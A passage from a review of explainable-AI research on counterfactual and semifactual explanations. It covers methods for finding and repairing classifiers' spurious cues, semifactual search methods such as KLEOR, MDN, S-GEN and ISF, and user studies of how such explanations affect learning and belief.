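In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, later acknowledged a weakness in the non-adversarial rate. Some meaningless patterns fool many networks at once, so they change the answers of both the classifier and its copy and pass as faithful explanations. In random samples, the researchers found that SCE often changed the answer by painting masks and textures onto faces, which they think explains part of its high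 scores.

In the hair colour experiments, a high non-adversarial rate did not guarantee a large gain. A diffusion autoencoder that makes one fixed kind of edit had a non-adversarial rate of 95 per cent on blond and non-blond faces, but its average gain was only 5 per cent and varied widely between runs. SCE had a rate of 97 per cent and a gain of 23 per cent.

A more powerful generator can also raise measured faithfulness while making the measure less meaningful, according to *GRAIL* (2026), which explains classifications of time series rather than images. Its test compares realistic replacements for part of a series with crude ones, and the more a generator learns, the more its replacements resemble the crude ones. *GRAIL* therefore checks the generator separately by testing how often real values fall within the range it predicts. The predictions were unreliable on the same data where the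 explanations had seemed most faithful.

Bender and colleagues argue that gain should decide between methods, because it is ultimately based on a classifier's accuracy on real images. The classifier learns nothing useful from a meaningless pattern, so such a pattern can't raise the gain. They concede that gain is a coarse measure and depends on who judges the counterfactuals, and they call for a study in which people rate unselected images without knowing which method made them.

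### Finding and repairing spurious cues

The gain measure relies on a repair procedure called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) tests in detail. CFKD uses SCE to make counterfactuals of the training images and shows each one to a teacher beside the original. Suppose a counterfactual gives a serious face a darker tag, and the classifier's output changes to "smiling". The person is still serious, so the teacher labels the image "serious" and CFKD adds it to the training data. If the counterfactual had made the person smile, CFKD would have left it out. The classifier is then trained on the enlarged dataset, in which the tag predicts smiling less reliably.

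Each test used about 1,000 images, and in four of the five datasets the cue matched the class in 98 per cent of the images. In the Follicles dataset, which shows ovarian tissue from rats, size is a natural cue. Mature follicles tend to be larger, but biologists classify follicles by their layers of cells. In Camelyon17, which shows tissue with and without breast cancer, the cue is the tint of each hospital's images. The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and cue.

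| Dataset and cue | Before repair | CFKD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, background | 51.1% | 94.5% | 78.6% |
| Smiling, copyright tag | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7% | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| Camelyon17, hospital | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Follicles, size | 65.9% | 83.9% | 79.8% |

Unlike CFKD, the best other method in each row had information about which images contained the cue. CFKD also worked when the cue matched the class in every training image. The generator must have been able to separate two features that always occurred together in the training images, so the confinement to $(z, z)$ in the opening example is not inevitable.

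Some of the improvement comes from having more varied images. On the faces with tags, random edits made with the same diffusion model, without using the classifier, raised accuracy from 51.3 to 63.1 per cent. Counterfactuals from DiME and FastDiME did no better, at 62.1 and 60.6 per cent. ACE reached 79.4 per cent, practically the same as SCE, although in the earlier experiment its gain on tagged faces had been little more than half of SCE's. ACE made no difference on Square or Camelyon17. The ranking of methods evidently depends on the classifier and the data.

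Bender and colleagues also replaced the oracle on the Square images with other teachers. A human teacher and a program that checked where the image had changed both improved the classifier. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. The human result is encouraging, but the human only had to judge whether a square had changed brightness.

Delzer and Bender extended the comparison to nine settings. CFKD had the highest average accuracy in six and the second highest in two. In the ninth, a version of Camelyon17 in which the cue was common in one class and rare in the other, accuracy stayed at 75.4 per cent, and accuracy on the hardest group fell from 42 to 36 per cent. CFKD's repairs were often incomplete in the other settings too. On the faces with tags, it raised accuracy on the hardest group from 7 to only 51 per cent.

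This was not an independent replication, although its title calls it a reproducibility study. Delzer and Bender both also worked on the 2025 CFKD paper, and the accuracies after repair are identical in the two papers for all five datasets in the table, so they probably come from the same runs. The new evidence comes from the four additional settings. Delzer and Bender also tested how well the competing methods work when a program has to guess which images contain the cue. They could not obtain usable guesses for four of the nine settings, which gives CFKD a practical advantage.

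The newest method from this group, DiDAE, finds spurious cues without a gradient search. It uses a large pretrained network and a dictionary of directions in that network's latent space, each ideally corresponding to one concept. DiDAE moves an image's latent features along one direction, staying within the range of real images, then generates a new image from them with a diffusion model. It runs the classifier on the new image and checks that the intended feature changed. Directions that often flip the classifier's prediction rank highest, and a person decides which of them are spurious.

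Bender and colleagues tried this on a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats. They had selected its training images so that jets of water were correlated with fireboats. In latent space, 444 edits to the jet appeared to flip the classifier's answer, and 92 still did so once the edited images were drawn and checked. For a direction automatically labelled "hertfordshire", the count fell from 309 to 4. The jet therefore ranked first, as it should, and the check showed that the other direction was mostly an artefact of latent space. Repairing the classifier raised its accuracy on images without a jet from 93.4 to 98.1 per cent.

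DiDAE also revealed a fault that nobody had planted, in a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. The classifier relied on a view down the railway tracks as evidence for "freight car". Repair raised its average accuracy from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent, but the relevant groups contained only 28 freight cars and 17 passenger cars with tracks, with one error in each. Many of the edits also redrew the whole scene instead of adding tracks, so a viewer could easily misread them. The paper's first author decided which directions were spurious.

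DiDAE had a higher gain than SCE on hair colour (35.5 per cent against 23.4) but a lower one on Square (77.0 against 90.6). It was also up to about 2,400 times faster, which matters for an audit that needs thousands of images.

### A test with known faults

Classifiers with planted faults could settle much of the dispute, because researchers would know the right explanation in advance. They would train one classifier on faces where an added tag correlates with smiling, and another on the same faces with the tags placed at random. They would then swap the tags on test images to confirm that only the first classifier relies on them. Each method would explain both classifiers using the same generator. A faithful method should mainly change the tag for the first classifier and the mouth for the second. If a method produces nearly the same images for both, those images reflect its generator rather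 than the classifiers.

The CFKD experiments come close to this. Before the classifiers were repaired, SCE changed the tag on a face, the background of a square or the size of a follicle. Afterwards, it changed the expression, the square or the layers of cells. However, these are selected examples, and researchers have not yet counted such changes for all the main methods on the same pair of classifiers.

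Such a test should measure the changes directly where possible, for instance by comparing changes in the tag's pixels with changes in the mouth's, so that the result does not depend on another network. Someone other than the methods' designers should choose the faults, and some faults should be spread across the image, like a hospital's tint, because a tag in a corner is unusually easy to isolate. A method that finds the planted faults could still miss an unknown number of natural ones, and testing whether people notice the faults in the images would require separate experiments. But if methods that produce realistic images kept drawing smiles for a classifier that responds only to tags, their high plausibility scores would count against them.

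## Semifactual explanations: how they are made and what they do to users

Unlike a counterfactual, a semifactual shows how far a feature can change without altering the classification. A semifactual could have exposed the network that classified faces as "smiling" mainly from a dark copyright tag. Its score was $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2 - 0.5$, where $x_1$ is the strength of the smile and $x_2$ the darkness of the tag. If a serious face without a tag is given the broadest possible smile, the score rises only from $-0.5$ to $-0.4$, which is still negative, so the network still classifies the face as "serious". A user told that the face would have been classified as "serious" even with a broad smile would know that something is wrong.

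The answer can stay the same for two reasons, however. In an example from Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2024), in *Even-if Explanations*, a company's model scores job applicants on three yes-or-no features:

$$s = 1 - 2\,(\text{part-time}) + 2\,(\text{asks for under \$5{,}000 a month}) + 0\,(\text{on-site}).$$

The model approves anyone with a score of 0 or more. An applicant who wants a full-time, on-site job for less than $5,000 scores 3. The model would still approve her if she wanted to work remotely, because it ignores that feature. It would also approve her if she asked for $5,000 or more, because salary has a weight of 2 and her score would only fall to 1. That score depends on her wanting full-time work; an otherwise identical part-time applicant who asked for the same salary would score $-1$ and be rejected. She cannot tell from the two semifactuals alone which feature the model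 ignores and which one merely makes no difference in her case.

### Better precedents

Semifactual explanations began in case-based reasoning, as an attempt to find more persuasive precedents. A case-based system normally explains a prediction by showing the stored case most like the query. Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004) argued in *Explanation oriented retrieval* that a case between the query and the decision boundary is more convincing. For example, if a system predicts that a patient with a moderate temperature can go home, a past patient discharged with a much higher temperature supports the prediction better than one discharged with the same temperature. This is an a fortiori argument, meaning that what held in the more extreme case should hold all the more in this one.

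To find such cases, an expert draws a curve for each feature and each class, showing how useful each difference from the query would be. If the system predicts that somebody is over the drink-driving limit, the curve for alcohol rises for stored cases of people who drank less and were still over the limit. It falls again for people who drank far less, because they are too unlike the query. The system then shows the case with the highest weighted average. An expert preferred this case to the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons, and in the ninth the nearest neighbour was identical to the query. But five features and two classes require ten curves, and according to Aryal and Keane, the researchers had to redraw their curves halfway through one of their user studies.

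Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, replaced the curves with the similarity measure that the classifier already uses. Their method first finds the nearest unlike neighbour, checking that it really lies across the boundary and is not a stray case on the query's own side. It then looks for a semifactual among the stored cases in the query's class, in one of three ways:

- Sim-Miss picks the case most similar to the unlike neighbour. If the query drank six units and the unlike neighbour three, a person with four units who was over the limit beats one with five.
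- Global-Sim does the same, but the case must be more similar to the query than the unlike neighbour is. This excludes cases on the far side of the neighbour, which can occur when a class occupies several separate regions.
- Attr-Sim checks the features individually. It prefers the case with the most features that are closer to the query's values than the unlike neighbour's are, and uses similarity to the unlike neighbour to break ties.

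Cummins and Bridge tested these methods on tabular data, including breathalyser results, from 127 drinkers in Dublin pubs one evening in 2005. Thirty staff and students compared pairs of explanations and chose the one that better convinced them of the prediction. Each method appeared in 90 comparisons. Participants preferred Sim-Miss in 61, Attr-Sim in 57, Global-Sim in 36 and the older method with expert curves in 14. Because of its strict conditions, Global-Sim found no suitable case for 41 per cent of queries, compared with 20 per cent for Sim-Miss.

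A third method, which Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham published in 2009, does not need an unlike neighbour. It fits a logistic regression to the stored cases around the query, then picks the nearby case in the query's class with the lowest predicted probability of being in that class. Aryal and Keane report that users were more satisfied with these explanations than with nearest neighbours, and more confident in them.

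### Why the largest change is often unrealistic

Alfano and colleagues use the usual aim as their definition. For inputs made of yes-or-no features, a semifactual is an input in the query's class that differs from the query in as many features as possible. For a linear model, it is easy to find by switching features one at a time, starting with those that least lower the score for the current answer. In the hiring example, switching "on-site" doesn't lower the score, and switching either of the other two features lowers it by 2 points. The applicant has 3 points to spare, so she can switch "on-site" and one other feature, but not all three. For neural networks, the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve every large case in a reasonable time. Finding the closest counterfactual is equally hard.

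Plausibility is the more practical difficulty. A search for the closest counterfactual can leave the data manifold, but it stays near a real input. A search for the largest change that keeps the answer moves as far from the input as it can. The earlier two-feature classifier, with the score $x_1 + 3x_2 - 1$, answers "no" for the query $(0, 0)$ and also for $(-1000, 0)$ and $(0, -1000)$, so without further limits there is no largest change. With black-and-white images of digits, Alfano and colleagues' definition would favour something close to a photographic negative of the query, provided that the network still gave the same answer.

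Researchers therefore have to set a limit, and the simplest is to accept only real cases. In their 2023 survey, Aryal and Keane proposed Most Distant Neighbour (MDN) as a baseline for tabular data. It takes each feature in turn as the key feature, the one whose change the explanation will mention, and scores every stored case $x'$ in the query's class:

$$\frac{\text{number of features that match}}{F} + \frac{|x'_k - x_k|}{D_k}.$$

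Here $F$ is the number of features, $x_k$ is the query's value for the key feature, and $D_k$ is the largest difference in that feature among the cases being compared. Values within a fifth of a standard deviation count as matching. MDN returns the case with the highest score for any key feature.

This score can favour a case that has little in common with the query. Suppose there are five features. A case that matches on four and differs in the fifth by 30 per cent of the maximum scores $0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1$. Another that matches on only one but has the most extreme key value scores $0.2 + 1 = 1.2$, so MDN selects it. In three of the seven datasets that Aryal and Keane tried, every semifactual from MDN differed from the query in three or more features. In 2024 they began dividing the score by the number of features that differ, which leaves the first case at 1.1 and lowers the second to 0.3.

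MDN's semifactuals are real cases from the data, but they can be unusual. In the 2023 tests, MDN came fourth of five methods on closeness to the query's class as a whole, probably because it picks outliers. When Aryal and Keane measured plausibility a year later by the distance to the nearest training example, it came second of eight. A borrower with an enormous income, for example, may be close to another borrower in the data but far from the typical one. Doyle and colleagues had already noticed that cases very close to the boundary are often outliers and therefore less convincing.

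For images, researchers use generators instead of stored examples, as in PIECE and Mirror-CFE. C2C-VAE, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a variational autoencoder on the differences between members of two classes. It uses these differences to construct a guide, an example of the counterfactual class that resembles the query, and then blends the codes of the two:

$$x' = G\bigl((1 - \lambda)\,E(x) + \lambda\,E(x_{\text{guide}})\bigr).$$

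$E$ turns an input into a code and $G$ turns the code back into an input. A small $\lambda$ is meant to give a semifactual and a larger one a counterfactual. But the formula does not involve the classifier, so a blend with $\lambda = 0.2$ may change the class if the query is close to the boundary, and somebody has to check each result.

Aryal (2024), in *Semi-factual Explanations in AI*, notes that images have received less attention than tabular data. One reason may be that a semifactual depends on people seeing how large a change is and expecting it to matter. A phrase like "twice your income" makes the size obvious, but with a redrawn digit, people have to compare two pictures and decide whether the difference should have changed the answer.

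### Semifactuals for good news

Most early examples of semifactuals explained refusals. Kenny and Huang (2023) argue in *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes* that telling a loan applicant she would be refused even if she had twice the savings gives her little she can use, and may lead her to conclude that her situation is hopeless. They explain acceptances instead. For example, a bank could tell a successful applicant that it would lend her the money even if she halved her down-payment. Banks have little reason to volunteer this, since larger down-payments reduce their risk.

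Distance alone is a poor objective here, because a change can be large and unwelcome. Kenny and Huang replace it with gain, the benefit to the user. For somebody who wants more time with her family, working fewer hours is a positive gain and working more hours a negative one. Their method, S-GEN, looks for $m$ changes $a_1, \dots, a_m$ that solve

$$\max_{a_1, \dots, a_m}\ \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} P(x, a_i)\, G(x, a_i) + \gamma R,$$

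on the condition that the good outcome also holds for inputs close to each result. $G$ is the gain, $P$ the plausibility of the changed input, and $R$ the average distance between the suggestions, which rewards variety. Because S-GEN multiplies gain by plausibility, a gain of 10 with a plausibility of 0.1 counts for 1, and a gain of 3 with a plausibility of 0.8 counts for 2.4. The condition about close inputs protects people who need time to act. A buyer who decides to borrow three times as much may spend six months finding a house, and may take out another credit card in the meantime.

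A change to one feature can affect others. Somebody who works fewer hours will usually earn less, so a semifactual that changes only the hours describes an unlikely person. If a causal model of the features is available, S-GEN works out these effects before it computes the gain. On a standard income dataset, including these effects raised the average gain from 0.055 to 0.063.

S-GEN achieved larger gains than the methods Kenny and Huang compared it with, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Someone has to define by hand what each user would count as a gain. In their tests, Kenny and Huang defined it as distance from the query within permitted ranges, which S-GEN maximises. Several competitors were counterfactual methods that they had stopped short of the decision boundary.

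### Naming the feature that holds the decision in place

The job applicant could ask for more money because she wanted to work full-time, but a bare semifactual would leave out this reason. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, by Aryal and Keane, adds such reasons to semifactuals. In its main example, a bank has approved a $20,000 loan for Mark, who has a fair credit score of 550. From a bare semifactual, Mark learns that the bank would have approved even $65,000. The informative version adds that this is because of his credit score. The loan amount is the key feature, and Aryal and Keane call the credit score the hidden feature.

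The method, ISF, first searches for semifactuals $x'$ with two aims: to make the change in the key feature, $|x'_k - x_k|$, as large as possible, and to keep the total change in all other features as small as possible. The class must stay the same, and the result must also satisfy

$$\bigl|\log p(x') - \mu\bigr| \le 1.5\,\sigma,$$

where $p$ is an estimate of the density of the data, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\log p$ over real cases. This is the limit that stops the search from running off the edge of the data. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidates and keeps the best, returns a set of solutions. ISF then looks for the hidden feature:

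1. Create ten intermediate inputs between the query and the semifactual, such as Mark's application with steadily larger loans.
2. For each input, compute how much each feature contributes to the classifier's answer, using SHAP, a standard way of dividing a prediction among its features.
3. Measure the trend in each contribution with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the contribution rises at every step and $-1$ if it falls at every step.
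4. Keep only semifactuals for which the key feature's trend is below $-0.3$, and name as the hidden feature the one with the strongest upward trend.
5. Repeat the procedure with every feature as the key feature, and return the semifactual whose key feature weakens most consistently.

Aryal and Keane call this pattern a seesaw. As Mark's loan amount grows, it supports approval less, while his credit score contributes more even though the score itself does not change. They had found the pattern in 89 per cent of about 10,000 of the best semifactuals from eight older methods. ISF produced it for almost every query in four of five tabular datasets. ISF also changed fewer features than the older methods on every dataset, and its results were more clearly in the query's class.

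The pattern is only indirect evidence that the hidden feature keeps the decision from changing. In a linear model, a feature's contribution depends only on its own value, so a credit score that stays at 550 would contribute the same amount at every step. The hiring model therefore has no seesaw pattern, although full-time work is clearly what protects the applicant. Kendall's tau also measures only how consistently a contribution rises, so a rise from 0.200 to 0.210 in equal steps would score a perfect 1, higher than a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 with a single dip. A more direct check, which ISF does not include, would be to lower Mark's credit score and see whether the bank's model then refuses the $65,000.

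### Are counterfactuals useful guides?

KLEOR, C2C-VAE and PIECE all use a counterfactual to guide their search for a semifactual. This seems sensible, since people expect the features that flip a decision to matter. In 2024, Aryal and Keane compared these methods and a modified counterfactual method called DiCE with four that search without a counterfactual: the local method of Nugent and colleagues, MDN, S-GEN and DSER. DSER, by Artelt and Hammer, explains why a system declined to make a prediction by showing that it would still have declined if a feature had been different.

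Aryal and Keane ran all eight methods on seven tabular datasets. They measured the distance from the query (further is better), the distance to the nearest training example, how easily the classifier could confuse the result with the other class, how stable the result was under small changes to the query, and how few features changed. The three methods with the best average ranks were these (1 is best and 8 is worst):

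| Method | Uses a counterfactual | Distance from query | Plausibility | Avoiding confusion | Stability | Few changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDN | No | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| C2C-VAE | Yes | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Local method | No | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

Methods with and without a counterfactual guide alternated in the overall ranking, so a guide is not necessary. Using real cases mattered more for plausibility. KLEOR, MDN and the local method, which return stored cases, produced more plausible semifactuals than the methods that generate new cases.

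The scores also show the conflict between large changes and realism. On a scale from 0 to 1, S-GEN's semifactuals were on average 0.49 from the query and 0.23 from the nearest training example, compared with 0.32 and 0.12 for KLEOR's. C2C-VAE got nearly as far from the query as S-GEN (0.48) and stayed much closer to the data (0.14), but it changed many features and often produced semifactuals in regions where the classifier could confuse the two classes. DSER's semifactuals were easy to read because they nearly always changed a single feature, but they were of little use because the change was so small, with an average distance from the query of 0.03.

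Researchers chose all these measures, and Aryal and Keane admit they do not know whether people find any of the methods' results convincing or useful.

### How "even if" changes beliefs about causes

The best evidence on how semifactuals affect people comes from psychology and does not involve a classifier. In *Semifactual "even if" thinking*, McCloy and Byrne (2002) asked 367 students to imagine being an Olympic runner with a sprained ankle who had to choose between a well-known painkiller with side effects and a newer one whose side effects were unknown. In the scenario, the runner took the well-known painkiller, felt sick and drowsy, and missed a medal by a tenth of a second.

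Some students then completed a sentence beginning "even if", some completed one beginning "if only", and the rest did neither. Separately, some learned that athletes who took the newer drug had suffered the same side effects, some learned that they had suffered none, and the rest learned nothing about those athletes. Everyone rated, from 1 to 9, how much the choice of drug had caused the defeat, how much they regretted that choice, and how bad they felt about the outcome.

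| Group | Choice caused the defeat | Regret | Feeling bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed "even if ..." | 4.82 | 5.29 | 6.68 |
| Completed "if only ..." | 5.23 | 5.36 | 7.29 |
| Completed neither | 5.67 | 5.88 | 7.30 |
| Learned that the newer drug had the same side effects | 4.26 | 4.08 | 7.07 |
| Learned that it had none | 6.23 | 6.78 | 7.06 |
| Learned nothing about it | 5.25 | 5.73 | 7.16 |

Completing an "even if" sentence made students see the choice as less of a cause and feel less bad, compared with completing neither an "even if" nor an "if only" sentence. It did not reliably reduce regret, which fell only when students learned that the other drug would have had the same effects. Later papers on explainable AI often add that "if only" thoughts strengthen causal beliefs. In this experiment, completing an "if only" sentence did not strengthen them, but learning about a drug without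 side effects did.

A semifactual from a classifier probably works more like the information about the other drug, because the user does not have to imagine the outcome. This information had the larger effects, about one point on causation and more than one and a half on regret. An explanation should weaken false beliefs about what matters, and the students were right to change their minds. If both drugs cause nausea, the choice between them did not cause anyone to lose a medal.

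But a true "even if" statement can also draw attention away from an alternative that would have changed the outcome. In a second experiment, 117 students completed "even if" and "if only" sentences about Philip, who has an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. In one version, the reaction is caused by chocolate ice cream, which is also in the chocolate sundae on the menu but not in the banana split. In versions like this, with one safe dish and one unsafe one, 54 per cent of "even if" completions mentioned the unsafe dish and 15 per cent the safe one. Of the "if only" completions, 8 per cent mentioned the unsafe dish and 58 per cent the safe one. Philip would indeed have had a reaction even if he had chosen the chocolate sundae, but somebody who hears only this might not think of the banana split. A bank that explains a refusal with a semifactual could likewise fail to mention a change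 that would have got the applicant her loan.

### Studies with automated decisions

Kenny and Huang ran what they describe as the first direct comparison of semifactuals and counterfactuals for automated decisions. Fifteen people read descriptions of six loan applications, three accepted and three rejected, and rated the usefulness of both kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. For accepted loans, semifactuals averaged 3.60 and counterfactuals 2.33. For rejected loans, semifactuals averaged 2.6 and counterfactuals 4.53.

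This supports Kenny and Huang's argument that semifactuals suit good news. A semifactual shows accepted applicants how they could get a better deal, while a counterfactual shows them how they could lose the loan. After a rejection, only the counterfactual offers a way forward. Kenny and Huang let participants decide what "useful" meant, and acknowledge that they measured only perceived usefulness. The ratings do not measure whether anyone understood the bank's model better.

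Two studies in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* used a similar design, again with tabular data about loans. Each had 15 participants, who saw 32 scenarios and picked the more useful of two explanations for each. In the first study, participants chose an explanation that named a hidden feature over a bare semifactual in 69 per cent of choices about accepted loans and 80 per cent of those about rejected loans. In the second, both explanations were bare semifactuals, and participants chose the one that ISF rated as good over the one it rated as bad in 69 per cent of choices about accepted loans and 81 per cent of those about rejected loans.

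These are clear preferences, but they have simpler explanations than the seesaw. Only the informative version gives a reason, and people may like any reason, even a wrong one. A third version that named an irrelevant feature would have tested this. In the second study, the good semifactuals also had more extreme values, so participants may just have found it more useful to learn that Mark could borrow $65,000 than that he could borrow a little more than he had asked for. Aryal and Keane suggest instead that people may sense another factor at work even when nobody mentions it, but the design cannot confirm this. The statistical tests also appear to treat the 240 choices per condition as independent, although only 15 people made them.

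A forced choice between two semifactuals also cannot show that either is good. The preferences were strongest for rejected loans, where Kenny and Huang's participants had rated semifactuals poorly. Neither study tested understanding, which could be done by asking people to predict what the bank would decide for the next applicant.

Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic (2024), in *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, asked ninety people to predict what a program would do. The program used reinforcement learning, which means it learned by trial and error which actions earn rewards. It moved around a small grid, where it had to shoot a dragon and could walk around trees and walls or chop them down. The participants first studied nine situations with semifactuals showing why the program had not chopped or shot. They were in three groups, each of which saw semifactuals from a different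 method. They then predicted the program's next action in new situations, without any explanations.

The group shown semifactuals from S-GEN predicted correctly 69 per cent of the time. The groups shown semifactuals from the two new methods, which look for alternatives in the program's recent past or near future, scored 75 and 78 per cent. The differences were not statistically significant. More importantly, no group went without semifactuals, so the study cannot show whether they helped. People might have predicted just as well after seeing only the nine situations.

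### Persuasion without understanding

Cummins and Bridge said they designed KLEOR to convince users that a prediction was correct, but they tested it only on correct predictions, so they could not find out whether it would also convince users to accept incorrect ones. The loan studies did not test this either, because their scenarios gave no independent way to judge whether the bank was right. An experiment could show people correct and incorrect decisions, with and without semifactuals, and record which decisions they accept. The persuasiveness of semifactuals would be a fault if it made people accept incorrect decisions more often too.

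The early methods gave users some evidence because they used real cases. If a stored case shows that somebody drank less and still failed a breathalyser test, that result doesn't depend on the classifier. A generated semifactual has no such independent label, because the classifier being explained also classifies the changed input. If a bank's model is biased, "even if you had asked for only $10,000, we would have refused" shows only that the model would have made the same biased decision for a smaller loan, but an applicant could easily take it as confirmation that the refusal was correct.

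Whether a user questions a decision after seeing a semifactual probably depends on what she knows. Everyone can see that a network is wrong to call a broad smile serious, so a semifactual showing this would raise suspicion. Few applicants know how much the size of a loan should matter to a lender, so they have less reason to be surprised. Aryal and Keane cite psychological research suggesting that semifactuals discourage people from questioning an outcome. The worry is well founded, but nobody has yet measured how strong this effect is for automated decisions.

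Kenny and Huang's solution is to give semifactuals only after good outcomes, so that they don't persuade anyone to accept a refusal. Semifactuals about good outcomes can still be dangerous, however. In one of their examples, a patient learns that she would still be at low risk of a disease even if she halved her dose of a drug. If the model is wrong about her, a convincing semifactual could do more harm than an unconvincing one. The classifier's prediction for a patient on half the dose may also differ from what would happen if this patient halved hers.

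Aryal and Keane want developers to check that a semifactual still holds after small changes to the input and does not depend on subtle interactions with features it leaves out. The semifactual about the job applicant's higher salary would fail the second check, because it depends on her wanting full-time work. Naming the omitted feature would help her, as long as the method identified the right one.

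Doyle's thesis, *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, describes an older system for treating bronchiolitis, a viral infection in young children, that went further. To help doctors decide whether they agreed with a recommendation, it added a short text to each precedent explaining why the case supported the recommendation and sometimes where it did not. Doyle and Cunningham, in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, found that explanations of this type, which also came with an estimate of the system's confidence, made the system more useful to practitioners.

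## Do people learn more from plausible counterfactuals or from closest ones?

Two studies from 2022 seem to have opposite results, but their tasks were very different and only the first involved learning. In the first, people learned an unfamiliar task better from the closest counterfactuals than from ones taken from the training data. In the second, people who made their own counterfactuals changed far more than they needed to and drew something close to a typical member of the new class.

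### A game about feeding aliens

For the first study, Kuhl and colleagues built an online game in which players run a zoo without knowing what its aliens eat. The zoo starts with 10 aliens. In each of 12 rounds, the player feeds them up to six leaves of each of five plants. A model predicts a growth rate between 0 and 2 from this choice, and the game multiplies the number of aliens by that rate. After every second round, the player sees the last two choices next to counterfactuals, here choices that would have led to more growth.

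The model was a small decision tree trained on data that followed a hidden rule. More leaves of plant 2 meant faster growth, but only if the meal also had one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four leaves of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 made no difference.

One group of players received the closest counterfactuals. The other received what Kuhl and colleagues call computationally plausible counterfactuals, which all occurred in the training data. Kuhl and colleagues expected the second group to do better because repeatedly seeing representative examples should give people a more accurate idea of the data.

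The researchers recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and excluded 26 who had rushed, failed attention checks or kept repeating the same answers. This left 40 people in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. The closest group did better towards the end, by 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12. The two groups' progress over the rounds differed significantly (p = 0.017), but their averages over the whole game did not (p = 0.11).

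The gap in the last round probably overstates the difference in learning, because growth compounds. A player whose meals always multiply the aliens by 1.3 has 233 after 12 rounds, while a player whose meals always multiply them by 1.2 has 89, even though the first player's meals are only slightly better and neither player has learned anything.

The groups did not differ significantly on the other measures. They made their choices equally quickly and found the feedback equally helpful. When asked which of the five plants mattered, the closest group got 2.85 right on average and the other group 3.21. Guessing would give 2.5, and only the second group did significantly better than that.

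This result doesn't fit well with the most natural explanation of the closest group's success, which is that the closest counterfactuals make it easier to see which plants matter. For example, if a player serves five leaves of plant 2 and nothing else, the closest counterfactual could add just one leaf of plant 4, which matters, while a meal from the training data might also change plants 1 and 3. If players had learned the rule this way, the closest group should have been better at naming the relevant plants. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a near miss may motivate people or that a larger difference may be harder to take in, but they did not test either explanation.

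A more important limitation for the dispute over realism is that the experiment could not have detected a benefit of realism. Kuhl and colleagues generated every possible meal in equal numbers, then trained the model on a random sample, so meals were missing from the training data by chance rather than because they were unrealistic. The "plausible" counterfactuals were therefore further from the player's choice without being any more realistic, and players were free to serve any meal they liked. The experiment is still decent evidence that people learn less from more distant counterfactuals.

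### Correcting misread digits

Delaney and colleagues studied the counterfactuals people make without being shown any. They trained a network on MNIST, found that it misclassified 107 of the 10,000 test images, and chose 50 of these at random. They gave 42 computer science students a simple drawing program and told them, for example, that the network had classified a "5" as a "3". The students had to edit the image to help the network label it correctly. The researchers told half of them to make the smallest changes possible.

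Delaney and colleagues ran four algorithms on the same images: a minimal-edit method, CEM, the prototype search of Van Looveren and Klaise, and REVISE. The students changed the images significantly more than the first three algorithms did. REVISE changed them about as much as the students did in Euclidean distance, and more in Manhattan distance. Students told to change as little as possible made smaller edits than the other students, but these were still much larger than the minimal-edit method's.

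In a smaller pilot, five students edited 30 sketches that a network had misclassified, using larger edits to add missing parts of the objects. The sketches came from a public collection of drawings made in 20 seconds. When the network labelled a helicopter as a mushroom, the students added rotor blades. Three of the algorithms changed a few pixels without making the sketch look more like a helicopter, and REVISE returned nothing. The students also completed a half-finished pizza. In both studies, they added pixels more often than they erased them.

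Delaney and colleagues checked whether the edited images were typical of their new class by comparing them with prototypes, representative real images selected from each class. They measured how similar two images were by how similarly each would change the network's weights in training. By this measure, the students' images were closer to the prototypes than those of any algorithm, for both digits and sketches.

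The usual plausibility measures gave a less tidy result. These are the scores for the digits:

| Source of the images | Mean probability under dropout (higher is better) | Spread under dropout (lower is better) | IM1 (lower is better) | Local outlier score (higher is better) | Substitutability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal edit | 0.62 | 0.33 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 43% |
| CEM | 0.59 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 43% |
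| Prototype search | 0.66 | 0.30 | 1.01 | 0.08 | 49% |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 0.23 | 1.04 | 0.32 | 46% |
| Students | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 50% |

REVISE has by far the best local outlier score but the worst mean probability under dropout and the worst IM1. Its digits would rank as more plausible than the students' drawings on the outlier score alone, but below invisible edits on the dropout mean alone.

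On the sketches, REVISE had the best IM1 and outlier score, but again the worst mean probability, at 0.16. Its spread was the lowest, at 0.03, but only because the network consistently gave the intended class a low probability. These averages exclude the many sketches on which REVISE failed.

### What the drawings can and cannot show

Each algorithm produced one counterfactual per image, but 42 students had edited every digit. Delaney and colleagues therefore averaged the students' drawings pixel by pixel and compared the average with the algorithms' results. Averaging affects their two main findings differently. If $x$ is the query and $x'_1, \dots, x'_n$ are the edited versions, the triangle inequality gives

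$$\Bigl\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} x'_j - x \Bigr\| \ \le\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \| x'_j - x \| .$$

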